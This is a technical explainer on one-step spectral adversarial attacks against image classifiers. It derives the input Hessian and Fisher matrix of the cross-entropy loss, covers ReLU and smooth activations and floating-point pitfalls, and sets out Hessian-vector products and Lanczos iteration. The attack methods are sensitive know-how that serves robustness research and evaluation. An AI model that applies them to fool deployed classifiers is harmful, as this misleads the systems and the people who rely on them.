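# Lanczos estimation of the top Hessian eigenvalues of a network's loss for one-step spectral adversarial attacks

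## Background: adversarial perturbations, gradients and curvature

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In image recognition, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Most methods for finding one follow the gradient of the model's loss, the direction in which the loss increases fastest from the current image. A spectral attack instead moves the image in the direction along which the loss, or the model's output distribution, curves most sharply. That direction is the top eigenvector of a matrix of second derivatives, which is too big to store for a photograph of ordinary size. Attackers can estimate the eigenvector with Lanczos iteration, a numerical method that only needs to multiply the matrix by vectors. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection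 under the Fisher Information Metric*, introduced one such attack, the one-step spectral attack (OSSA).

### From pixels to a loss

A colour image enters a classifier as a list x of d numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network turns x into K scores, one per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

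p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the true class is y, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of y:

L(x) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The loss is close to zero when the network gives the true class a probability near one. It is 0.69 when that probability is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes x to raise the loss.

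However, a perturbation can raise the loss without changing the predicted label, as when the probability of the true class drops from 0.95 to 0.55. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, call this a pseudo-attack and attribute it to the practice of maximising the loss. They instead train on perturbations along a top eigenvector, so the choice between gradient and curvature remains open.

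### Budgets, gradient steps and stronger attacks

An attacker with no limits could replace the image with a different one, so every attack has a budget ε that limits the size of the perturbation δ. Size is usually measured by the l2 norm, which is ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), or the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the usual budgets: 8/255 in l-infinity for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (collections of 32x32 colour images in 10 and 100 classes), 4/255 in l-infinity for the larger photographs of ImageNet, and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10. The l-infinity and l2 budgets are not interchangeable, since shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget.

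The gradient step is the simplest attack. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to x. A very small perturbation raises the loss by about gᵀδ, and the δ that makes this product largest depends on the norm:

- l2 budget: δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂
- l-infinity budget: δ = ε sign(g)

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the l2 form as "Fast Gradient L2". The sign form is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It moves every pixel up or down by the full budget, and the tiny effects add up across thousands of pixels. The sign step is exactly the worst perturbation within the budget for logistic regression, whose score is linear in the input, but only an approximation for a deep network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016)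 stresses that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step many times at a smaller size, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the image back inside the budget if it leaves. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but this conjecture does not cover attacks that use second derivatives.

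Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) presents AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, the gradient-based FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. In tests on more than 50 models, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, below the published figure for all but one. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is now the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. In Bunzel's survey of that leaderboard, the most robust CIFAR-10 model has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 93.6% on clean images.

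One finding from the AutoAttack work bears directly on any claim that curvature beats the gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

g = Σ_i p_i ∇z_i − ∇z_y

When p_y is close to 1, the terms of the gradient nearly cancel, and the result can round to exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic. Croce and Hein found that the gradient vanished in almost every coordinate on one CIFAR-10 model, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes no predictions, was enough to make the robustness estimate far more accurate. When another attack outperforms a gradient attack on such a model, rounding error may be the only reason.

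### What curvature adds

A single gradient step can be a much weaker attack than PGD at the same budget. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. (2018) measured the gap on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The network's accuracy was 38.0% after one sign step and 0.2% after twenty steps of PGD. When they fine-tuned the same network on adversarial examples, the two figures became 61.0% and 56.9%. They explain the difference by curvature, arguing that the original network's loss bends so sharply around each image that the gradient at x becomes inaccurate before the step ends, while the fine-tuned network's loss is close enough to linear for one step to follow.

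The second-order Taylor expansion puts the bend into the formula:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the Hessian, the d-by-d matrix whose entry in row i and column j, ∂²L/∂x_i∂x_j, measures how the slope of the loss in pixel value i changes as pixel value j changes. For a unit vector u, uᵀHu is the curvature of the loss at x in direction u. The expansion is reliable only for small δ, and a budget of 8/255 may not be small enough for a given network.

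For the same gradient, higher curvature reduces the distance an attacker has to move. Suppose, in one dimension, that the loss has slope 1 at the image and must rise by 1 before the label flips. The attacker has to move a distance of 1 if the curvature is 0, 0.5 if it is 4, and a third if it is 12.

In more than one dimension, the attacker also has to choose a direction, and the eigenvectors of H help with that choice. An eigenvector of H is a direction u that H only scales, so Hu = λu, where λ is its eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, it has d orthogonal eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. Among all steps of a fixed l2 length, the one along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue maximizes the second-order term.

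A long, narrow bowl gives the picture. Take a loss with only two inputs, a and b:

L(a, b) = ½ (5a² + 8ab + 5b²)

Its Hessian has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The top eigenvector points along the diagonal (1, 1), where the bowl is steepest, and has eigenvalue 9. The other points along (1, −1), where the bowl is shallowest, and has eigenvalue 1. From the bottom, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.045 along the steep diagonal, by 0.005 along the shallow one, and by 0.025 along the a-axis. The steepest direction changes both inputs together, so it can't be found by examining a or b alone. The gradient is zero at the bottom, so it gives no direction for a step. The top eigenvector gives one only up to sign. As Zhao and colleagues put it, an eigenvector "gives a straight line, not a direction", and here the bowl rises equally fast along (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

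Away from the bottom, the better method depends on the budget. At the point (1, −1), the gradient runs along the shallow valley, at right angles to the top eigenvector. A step of length r along the gradient raises the loss by 1.41r + 0.5r², while a step of the same length along the eigenvector raises it by 4.5r². The gradient step is therefore better for r below about 0.35, and the eigenvector step is better above that. This pattern holds quite generally because the first-order term grows in proportion to the step and the second-order term with its square, so wherever the gradient is not zero, the gradient step is better for a small enough budget.

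Real networks are rarely as lopsided as this example. Averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a cosine of 0.43 between the gradient and the top eigenvector of H, where two random directions would give about 0.02. The two directions were therefore clearly related, though still some 65 degrees apart. After adversarial fine-tuning the cosine rose to 0.90, which makes them close to parallel. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) proved that in networks built from piecewise linear units, the top eigenvector is nearly parallel to the gradient when there are many classes and the prediction is confident, and the Hessian then adds little. In their ImageNet experiments, the Hessian mattered mainly where the network was unsure. *Input Hessian Regularization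 of Neural Networks* (2020), however, cites earlier evidence that adversarial directions can correlate strongly with directions of high curvature. If the gradient also lies close to those directions, this correlation does not favour either method.

### Two different Hessians

A spectral attack uses the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, a matrix of second derivatives that must be computed anew for each image. In deep learning, "the Hessian" usually refers to the second derivatives with respect to the network's weights. That matrix describes how the loss, typically averaged over a dataset, changes as training moves the weights, and a trained model has only one.

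Most work on Lanczos iteration in deep learning concerns the weights. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) explained the main variant, stochastic Lanczos quadrature, to a machine-learning audience, and the toolkit *PyHessian* (2019) packaged it for general use. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, used it to study training in a language model of 150 million parameters, and Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, applied it to models of up to 100 billion. These studies show that the method works on very large matrices. They are weaker evidence about attacks, because quadrature estimates the distribution of eigenvalues, whereas an attacker needs one particular eigenvector, and a new one for each image.

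The curvature of the weight Hessian also can't stand in for that of the input Hessian. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) measured both on the same small CIFAR-10 network, trained with different batch sizes (the number of images per training update). When the batch size increased from 16 to 2,048, the top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian on the training data rose from 0.64 to 80.18, a factor of 125. The top eigenvalue of the input Hessian went from 2.69 to 5.18, and was below 2.69 at several sizes in between. From here on, "Hessian" means the input Hessian unless the weights are named.

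### The size of the matrix

The input Hessian has d² entries, and d grows quickly with the size of the image.

| Image | d | Entries in H | Memory in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32x32, colour | 3,072 | 9.4 million | 38 MB |
| 224x224, colour | 150,528 | 22.7 billion | about 91 GB |

Storing the matrix is manageable for one small image but a nuisance for thousands. At the larger size, which is a standard input size for ImageNet networks, it takes 91 GB per image. Time is a worse problem than memory, because the number of operations in a full eigen-decomposition by the usual dense methods grows with the cube of d. Going from the small image to the large one multiplies d by 49 and the number of operations by nearly 118,000. Zhao and colleagues, whose matrix has the same dimensions, list the full decomposition for ImageNet as "intractable".

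An attacker does not need the whole matrix H. Automatic differentiation, which already computes gradients, can also compute the product of H with any vector without forming H. Singla and colleagues say that one such product takes about as long to compute as one gradient. Lanczos iteration estimates the top eigenvector from a series of these products.

The attack moves the image along the estimated top eigenvector, so its value depends first on how accurate that direction is. An estimate can get the top eigenvalue right and the direction wrong, particularly when the two largest eigenvalues are close together. If each Hessian-vector product takes about as long as a gradient, a "one-step" attack that uses twenty products takes about as long as a twenty-step PGD attack. The hardest question is whether the eigenvector direction fools a classifier more often than the gradient does at the same norm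 and compute budget.

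## Theory: the exact form of the loss Hessian at an input

The input affects the loss only through the K logits, so the input Hessian H is exactly the sum of two terms, one from the curvature of the softmax and one from the curvature of the network that produces the logits. Many image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which turn a number t into max(0, t). In those networks the second term is zero at almost every input, so H equals the Fisher matrix that OSSA uses.

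### Differentiating the loss twice

Let y_k be 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Let J be the logit Jacobian, the K-by-d matrix whose row k is the gradient of logit z_k with respect to the input. In this notation, the loss gradient from the previous section is

g = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇z_k = Jᵀ(p − y)

Here p_k − y_k is the derivative of the loss with respect to z_k. Both it and ∇z_k depend on x, so a second differentiation needs the product rule. Differentiating ∇z_k gives ∇²z_k, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of logit k. Differentiating p_k needs the derivatives of the softmax:

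- ∂p_k/∂z_k = p_k(1 − p_k)
- ∂p_k/∂z_j = −p_k p_j, for j ≠ k

These are the entries of the K-by-K matrix A = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Putting the pieces together gives

H = JᵀAJ + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇²z_k

The first term remains even when every logit is a linear function of the pixels, because the softmax is nonlinear. The second term is the sum of the logits' Hessians, each weighted by the error in that class's predicted probability.

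This split is the Gauss-Newton decomposition, which researchers more often apply to the weights. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) applies it that way and drops the second term as an approximation. It also relies on an earlier theorem that curvature in the weights bounds curvature in the input. Because this is only an upper bound, it is consistent with the very different changes that Yao and colleagues measured in the two eigenvalues.

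### The Fisher matrix from the KL divergence

OSSA starts from the output distribution instead of the loss. Zhao and colleagues look for the small perturbation that changes the class probabilities most, and they measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(δ) = Σ_k p_k(x) [log p_k(x) − log p_k(x + δ)]

This is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, write out its Taylor expansion. The first-order term is −δᵀ Σ_k p_k ∇log p_k. Since p_k ∇log p_k is just ∇p_k, and the probabilities always sum to 1, this term is zero. The second-order term depends on the second derivatives of the log-probabilities:

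∇²log p_k = ∇²p_k / p_k − (∇log p_k)(∇log p_k)ᵀ

When these are multiplied by p_k and added up, the ∇²p_k parts cancel, again because the probabilities sum to 1. The outer products remain:

D(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = Σ_k p_k (∇log p_k)(∇log p_k)ᵀ

F is the input Fisher matrix. The gradient of a log-probability is ∇log p_k = ∇z_k − m, where m = Σ_j p_j ∇z_j is the average logit gradient. F is therefore the covariance matrix of the logit gradients when the class is drawn from p. Multiplying out the covariance gives F = JᵀAJ, the first term of H.

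The derivation does not depend on the activation function, so F equals the first term of H for any differentiable network that ends in a softmax. If the label were drawn at random from p, p_k − y_k would average to zero for every class. The second term of H would then also average to zero, and the average of H would be F.

The expansion holds for small δ. Zhang and colleagues estimated its error on CIFAR-10 for four adversarially trained networks, with l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. The error ranged from 0.000027 to 0.0017. They consider this negligible compared with the top eigenvalue of F, but the relevant comparison is with ½δᵀFδ. Their ResNet-18 had an average top eigenvalue of 0.77 and an error of 0.00068. For that network, ½δᵀFδ would average between 0.0004 and 0.0034 for random perturbations using the full budget, so the error might not be small by comparison. These figures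 don't show how accurate the approximation is along the top eigenvector.

### In a ReLU network the two matrices coincide

At any given input, some of a ReLU network's units are on and the others are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function plus a constant, z = Jx + b. The input space is therefore divided into regions, with a different J and b in each. Inside a region every ∇²z_k is zero, which leaves

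H = F = JᵀAJ

The only exceptions are inputs on a border between regions. These borders have zero volume, so the theorems hold "almost everywhere".

Yao and colleagues proved in 2018 that H is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) almost everywhere, and that its rank, the number of nonzero eigenvalues, is at most K. Their proof covers networks of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU units, with or without batch normalization. The paper's appendix gives the product form of H and the entries of A but does not combine them into the closed form. Singla and colleagues published the closed form in 2019 and used it to compute eigenvectors through the class Gram matrix, a K-by-K matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as H.

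Away from the borders between its linear regions, a ReLU network's logits have zero second derivatives, but its cross-entropy loss usually doesn't. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) presents the formula of Singla and colleagues as an approximation to the Hessian of a ReLU network, but the formula gives the exact Hessian of the loss away from those borders.

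A one-line argument shows that there are no negative eigenvalues. For any list v of K numbers,

vᵀAv = Σ_k p_k v_k² − (Σ_k p_k v_k)²

As the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out, this is the variance of v when the class is drawn at random from p, so it can't be negative. For a unit direction u in the input space, the curvature uᵀHu is therefore the variance, under p, of the rates at which the logits change along u. Curvature is high when a step changes the logits of the likely classes at very different rates. If a step raises every logit equally, the probabilities stay the same and the curvature is zero.

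A multiplied by a vector of ones is zero, so A has rank at most K − 1 rather than K, and so does H. At most 9 of the 3,072 eigenvalues can therefore be nonzero on CIFAR-10, and at most 999 of 150,528 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

The true label does not appear in JᵀAJ either. Inside a region, the −z_y term of the loss is linear, so all the curvature comes from the log Σ_j exp(z_j) term, which is the same for every label. An attacker can therefore find the top eigenvector without knowing the true label. Zhao and colleagues use the label only afterwards, to choose the sign that raises the loss.

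These results do not hold for every network with ReLU units. Attention layers multiply input-dependent quantities together, and layer normalization divides by an input-dependent quantity, so a vision transformer keeps the second term whatever activation function it uses.

### A three-class example

Suppose a ReLU classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose that the three logit gradients are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The matrix A is then

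| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.24 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Class 2 | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Class 3 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.09 |

Each row sums to zero. The eigenvalues are 0.4075, 0.1325 and 0. Because the logit gradients are orthonormal, H has the same two nonzero eigenvalues, and its other d − 2 eigenvalues are zero.

The top eigenvector of A is about (0.74, −0.67, −0.08). The corresponding input direction raises the logit of class 1 and lowers that of class 2, or the reverse, while hardly changing that of class 3. This shifts probability between the two most likely classes. The second eigenvector, (0.34, 0.47, −0.81), moves the logit of class 3 in the opposite direction to the other two.

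The quadratic formula for the KL divergence closely matches the exact value for a small step. For a step of length 0.1 along the top eigenvector, the formula gives ½ × 0.4075 × 0.01 = 0.00204. The exact divergence is 0.00201 in one direction and 0.00206 in the other.

If the true label is class 1, p − y is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). If it is class 2, p − y is (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). The gradient therefore changes with the label, while the Hessian stays the same.

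### Confident predictions have small eigenvalues

Every entry of A contains a product such as p_k(1 − p_k) or p_k p_j. When one probability approaches 1 and the rest approach 0, all these products approach 0, and so do the eigenvalues of A.

Zhang and colleagues turned this into a bound on the spectral norm of F, which for a matrix without negative eigenvalues is simply the top eigenvalue:

‖F‖₂ ≤ 2 · max_k p_k(1 − p_k) · ‖J‖₂²

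Here ‖J‖₂ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. The proof uses Gershgorin's theorem, which confines the eigenvalues of a matrix to intervals around its diagonal entries. For row k of A, the interval runs from 0 to 2p_k(1 − p_k). The paper's appendix includes the factor of 2, but its main text omits it, and the bound is wrong without it. In the three-class example, where ‖J‖₂ is 1, the bound without the 2 is 0.24, which is below the true eigenvalue of 0.4075. With the 2, the bound is 0.48.

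Two 2025 papers tighten the part of the bound that depends on the probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* shows that 2p_k(1 − p_k) bounds the eigenvalues of A and never exceeds one half. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, by Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, studies the softmax inside attention layers and proves that the top eigenvalue is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities. In the example, this second bound is 0.42, only 3% above the true value.

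With two classes, the top eigenvalue of A is exactly 2p(1 − p). The table compares this eigenvalue with the length of the gradient when the more probable class is the true one, again assuming orthonormal logit gradients.

| Probability of the true class | Top eigenvalue | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00020 | 0.00014 |

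Both columns shrink in proportion to 1 − p, so confidence weakens the two signals about equally. With more classes, the top eigenvalue of A on a confident prediction is between about 1 − p and 2(1 − p), depending on how the remaining probability is spread. Singla and colleagues worked out the case in which the other K − 1 classes each have probability ε. The top eigenvalue is then close to Kε, one eigenvalue is zero, and the rest are close to ε. With many classes, the top eigenvalue is therefore much larger than the others, and their result on alignment with the gradient is based on this.

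The top eigenvalue can be very small. Zhang and colleagues found that, for a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.09 over 500 images, but its reciprocal averaged nearly 98,000, so at least one image must have had a top eigenvalue of about 0.00001 or less.

A small eigenvalue alone does not show that an input is robust, although Zhang and colleagues describe such inputs as lying in a "stable and robust region". Multiplying all the logits in the three-class example by 20 leaves every prediction and the distance to every decision boundary unchanged. The eigenvalue falls from 0.41 to 0.0008, because the increase in confidence lowers it by more than the 400-fold growth in ‖J‖₂² raises it. The eigenvector's direction matters to the attacker, and it remains usable however small the eigenvalue is, provided that the computer can still resolve it.

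### What happens in single precision

Floating-point numbers are spaced much more finely near 0 than near 1. Single precision can store a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but it rounds 1 − 10⁻⁸ to 1. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named the resulting failure "softmax collapse" and found that it stopped small networks from learning arithmetic tasks.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculate that in single precision the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 16.6. The margin is the top logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the others. Logits of 9, −9 and −9 are enough to cause this rounding. If the top class is the true one, standard software then returns a loss of zero and a derivative of zero for its logit, while the derivatives for the other logits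 remain accurate. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in deep learning, the threshold is a margin of 5.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.996.

Their experiments concern training, but the same rounding also causes errors in the computed Hessian. Suppose there are two classes and the less likely one has a tiny probability q. The true A has rows (q, −q) and (−q, q), with eigenvalues 2q and 0. If a program computes diag(p) − ppᵀ after the top probability has rounded to 1, the rows become (0, −q) and (−q, q). The computed eigenvalues are about 1.62q and −0.62q, even though A can't have a negative eigenvalue, and the computed top eigenvector is 13 degrees off.

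A program that computes F from its defining sum, Σ_k p_k (∇log p_k)(∇log p_k)ᵀ, gets almost the right matrix where one that subtracts ppᵀ does not. In the sum, the unlikely class contributes a gradient of ordinary size multiplied by q, and single precision stores q accurately. Differences in arithmetic could therefore determine the outcome of a comparison between attacks on a very confident model, as they did for the model on which Croce and Hein saw the gradient vanish.

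One remedy is double precision, which raises the threshold to a margin of 36.7. Alternatively, Barron and colleagues rewrite the softmax and the loss so that the small exponentials are never added to 1, which keeps the derivatives accurate in single precision up to a margin of about 88.

### Kinks between the linear pieces

The formula H = JᵀAJ describes a ReLU network at one point inside one linear region. An attack takes a step of finite length, which may cross into other regions. The slope of a logit can jump at each border, and the Hessian at the starting point contains no information about these jumps.

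*Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) gives a minimal case, with one input, one ReLU unit and a squared loss:

L(x) = ½ (max(0, x) − 1)²

The loss has slope 0 for negative x and slope x − 1 for positive x, so at zero the slope drops from 0 to −1 and the loss bends sharply downwards. The second derivative is never negative on either side of this bend, since it is 0 on the left and 1 on the right.

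A finite difference of gradients can detect the bend. It estimates curvature by subtracting the gradient at x − h from the gradient at x + h and dividing by 2h. At x = 0.005 with h = 0.001, both points are to the right of the border and the estimate equals the exact second derivative, 1. With h = 0.01, the points are on opposite sides and the estimate is −49. This result depends mainly on h, because a gradient jump of fixed size is divided by 2h. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) notes the same effect for ReLU layers, where a second difference can be nonzero even though the exact second derivative is zero.

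The Hessian is therefore positive semidefinite within each linear region, but this does not make the loss convex as a whole. Yao and colleagues note that the network is not convex in its input, even though its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues almost everywhere.

For a single image, a sufficiently short step crosses no border, so the kinks have no effect. They still matter on average over many inputs, because a shorter step crosses fewer borders but still crosses some. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) analyses a ReLU unit whose input t varies from case to case, with probability density f(0) at the threshold. Shifting t by s changes the unit's average output by ½s²f(0) more than its slopes predict, or about 0.002 for a standard normal t and a shift of 0.1. This extra change grows with the square of the step, as the Hessian term does, so shrinking the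 step does not make it negligible by comparison.

An exact Hessian-vector product and a finite difference can therefore give different top eigenvectors for the same ReLU network and image. The exact product correctly describes the curvature of the loss very close to the image. A finite difference with h close to the attack budget may better describe how the loss changes over the whole step, but it no longer estimates H.

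### Smooth activations restore the second term

Some networks use smooth activation functions, and some researchers substitute one in order to measure curvature. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) replaces ReLU with softplus during its analysis, keeps the trained weights, and puts ReLU back afterwards. Softplus is

σ(t) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βt))

Softplus approaches ReLU as β grows. Its second derivative is a bump centred on zero, with height β/4 and width proportional to 1/β. The area under the bump is 1 for every β, because the slope rises from 0 to 1. Softplus spreads ReLU's abrupt change in slope over a short interval, so the change can appear in an ordinary Hessian.

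With smooth units the second term of H, Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇²z_k, is no longer zero. For a network with one hidden layer, in which unit i receives w_iᵀx + b_i and feeds logit k with weight a_ki, the term becomes

Σ_i [Σ_k (p_k − y_k) a_ki] σ″(w_iᵀx + b_i) w_i w_iᵀ

The bracket is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output of unit i. It is negative when a larger output would lower the loss, and a softplus unit then contributes negative curvature along w_i.

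A two-class classifier with a single scalar input shows how large the effect can be. Suppose z₁ is the softplus of x with β = 10 and z₂ is 0. At x = 0, p₁ is 0.517 and F is 0.062. If class 1 is the true label, the second term is −1.207 and H is −1.14. If class 2 is the true label, H is +1.36. H therefore depends on the label and need not be positive semidefinite, and its magnitude here is about twenty times that of F. Averaging the two values of H with the class probabilities 0.517 and 0.483 as weights gives 0.062, which is F.

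The choice between F and H now affects the attack. The top eigenvector of F still gives the direction in which the output distribution changes fastest, and F still has no negative eigenvalues. But the eigenvalue of H with the largest absolute value may be negative, in which case the second-order term lowers the loss for a step along its eigenvector. An attacker who uses H must therefore find its largest positive eigenvalue.

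When a prediction is confident and correct, every p_k − y_k is close to zero, so both terms of H shrink. When it is confident but wrong, A is still close to zero, but p_k − y_k is near −1 for the true class and near +1 for the predicted one, so the second term can make up almost all of H.

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained networks on adversarial examples and varied the peak of σ″ from 1 to 50, using three families of activation, including softplus and Swish. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10. This pattern held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for two architectures and three training methods. Below a peak of about 15, the three families had nearly the same robust accuracy at a given peak, which suggests that the height of the peak mattered more than the shape of the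 function. The second derivative of Swish, t/(1 + exp(−αt)), peaks at α/2, so ordinary Swish, with α = 1, peaks at 0.5, below the range that worked best.

Yu and colleagues explain the optimum using the Hessian with respect to the weights, whose diagonal entries also contain σ″ multiplied by the prediction error. They did not measure the input Hessian, and they trained each network only once. Their results show that activation curvature affects robustness, but not that it does so through the eigenvalues a spectral attack exploits.

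## Lanczos iteration, step by step

Each step of Lanczos iteration multiplies H or F by one vector, and the remaining arithmetic, on vectors of length d and a very small matrix, takes little time. The running time therefore depends on how long one product takes and how many products a good estimate requires.

### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves along v. The obvious way to estimate it is to compute the gradient at two points a small distance h apart:

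Hv ≈ [∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)] / h

The attacker usually has the gradient at x already, so this requires only one more. The step size h is hard to choose. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, points out that a large h leaves a large approximation error, while a small h loses digits when the computer adds the tiny hv to x and again when it subtracts two nearly identical gradients. For a 224x224 colour image, a typical entry of a unit vector v is about 0.0026. With h = 0.0001, a typical pixel moves by 0.00000026, which is only about four times the spacing of single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1, so rounding distorts v before it enters the network. A larger h avoids this, but in a ReLU network the step is then more likely to cross kinks between linear regions.

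Pearlmutter's method has no h. It differentiates the gradient computation itself, line by line. Take a network with one hidden layer, s = Wx + b, a = φ(s) and z = Va + c. Backpropagation computes e = Vᵀ(p − y) and then the gradient Wᵀ(φ′(s) ∘ e), where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With a dot for the rate of change along v, the forward pass becomes

- ṡ = Wv
- ȧ = φ′(s) ∘ ṡ
- ż = Vȧ

The rate of change of p − y is Aż, where A is the softmax matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, and the backward pass becomes

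- ė = VᵀAż
- Hv = Wᵀ(φ′(s) ∘ ė + φ″(s) ∘ ṡ ∘ e)

The result is exact up to rounding error. Deeper networks repeat the same lines for each layer, and automatic differentiation software generates these lines.

Pearlmutter estimates that a Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as one gradient. Martens and Sutskever, in *Training Deep and Recurrent Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, note that this assumes the network's activations are already in memory. Otherwise, the computation is closer to that of two gradients. An attacker can store the activations because the image and weights stay the same for the whole run.

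Standard software is slower than this. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts timed Hessian-vector products for a ResNet-34, a vision transformer and the language model BERT. In JAX, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the two transformers. The benchmark differentiated with respect to the weights, so the ratios may differ somewhat for derivatives with respect to a single input. If they carry over, twenty products take as long as 40 to 60 steps of PGD in JAX and up to 100 in PyTorch, and Singla and colleagues' estimate of one gradient per product understates how long spectral attacks take.

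### Products with the Fisher matrix

Since F = JᵀAJ, an attacker can multiply a vector v by F in three stages. A forward pass computes w = Jv, which has only K entries. Multiplying w by A then takes a few operations per class, because Aw = p ∘ w − (pᵀw)p. Finally, a backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ. Martens and Sutskever describe this procedure for the weights. In the one-hidden-layer network above, the procedure gives Hv without the φ″ term, so for ReLU units it returns exactly Hv.

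Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a finding that products with F run nearly twice as fast as general Hessian-vector products and use about half the memory. One product with F would then take roughly as long as one to two gradient computations.

Zhao and colleagues use a different formula for OSSA:

Fv = Σ_k p_k (g_kᵀv) g_k

Here g_k is the gradient the loss would have if k were the true label. This method also avoids forming F, but it needs K gradients. That is a modest amount of computation for ten classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, storing the gradients takes about 600 MB per image, and an attacker who does not store them must recompute them for every product. Zhao and colleagues therefore sample classes from p, drawing about a fifth as many samples as there are classes. For ImageNet that still means up to 200 gradients, whereas twenty products by the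 three-stage route take as much computation as perhaps 20 to 40 gradients.

Sampling can also break Lanczos iteration's assumption that every product uses the same matrix. Martens and Sutskever found that conjugate gradients, a closely related method, sometimes diverged when they drew a new batch of data for each product, so they recommend fixing the sample for the whole run. An attacker who samples classes should do the same, and should also switch off dropout and any other random layer.

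### The algorithm

*Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method* (Urschel, 2020) gives the method in a few lines. The version here is written for H but works for any symmetric matrix.

1. Choose a start vector b. Set q₁ = b/‖b‖, q₀ = 0, β₀ = 0 and i = 1.
2. Compute the product w = Hq_i.
3. Compute α_i = q_iᵀw.
4. Replace w by w − α_i q_i − β_{i−1} q_{i−1}.
5. Compute β_i = ‖w‖. If it is zero, stop. Otherwise set q_{i+1} = w/β_i, increase i by one and return to step 2.

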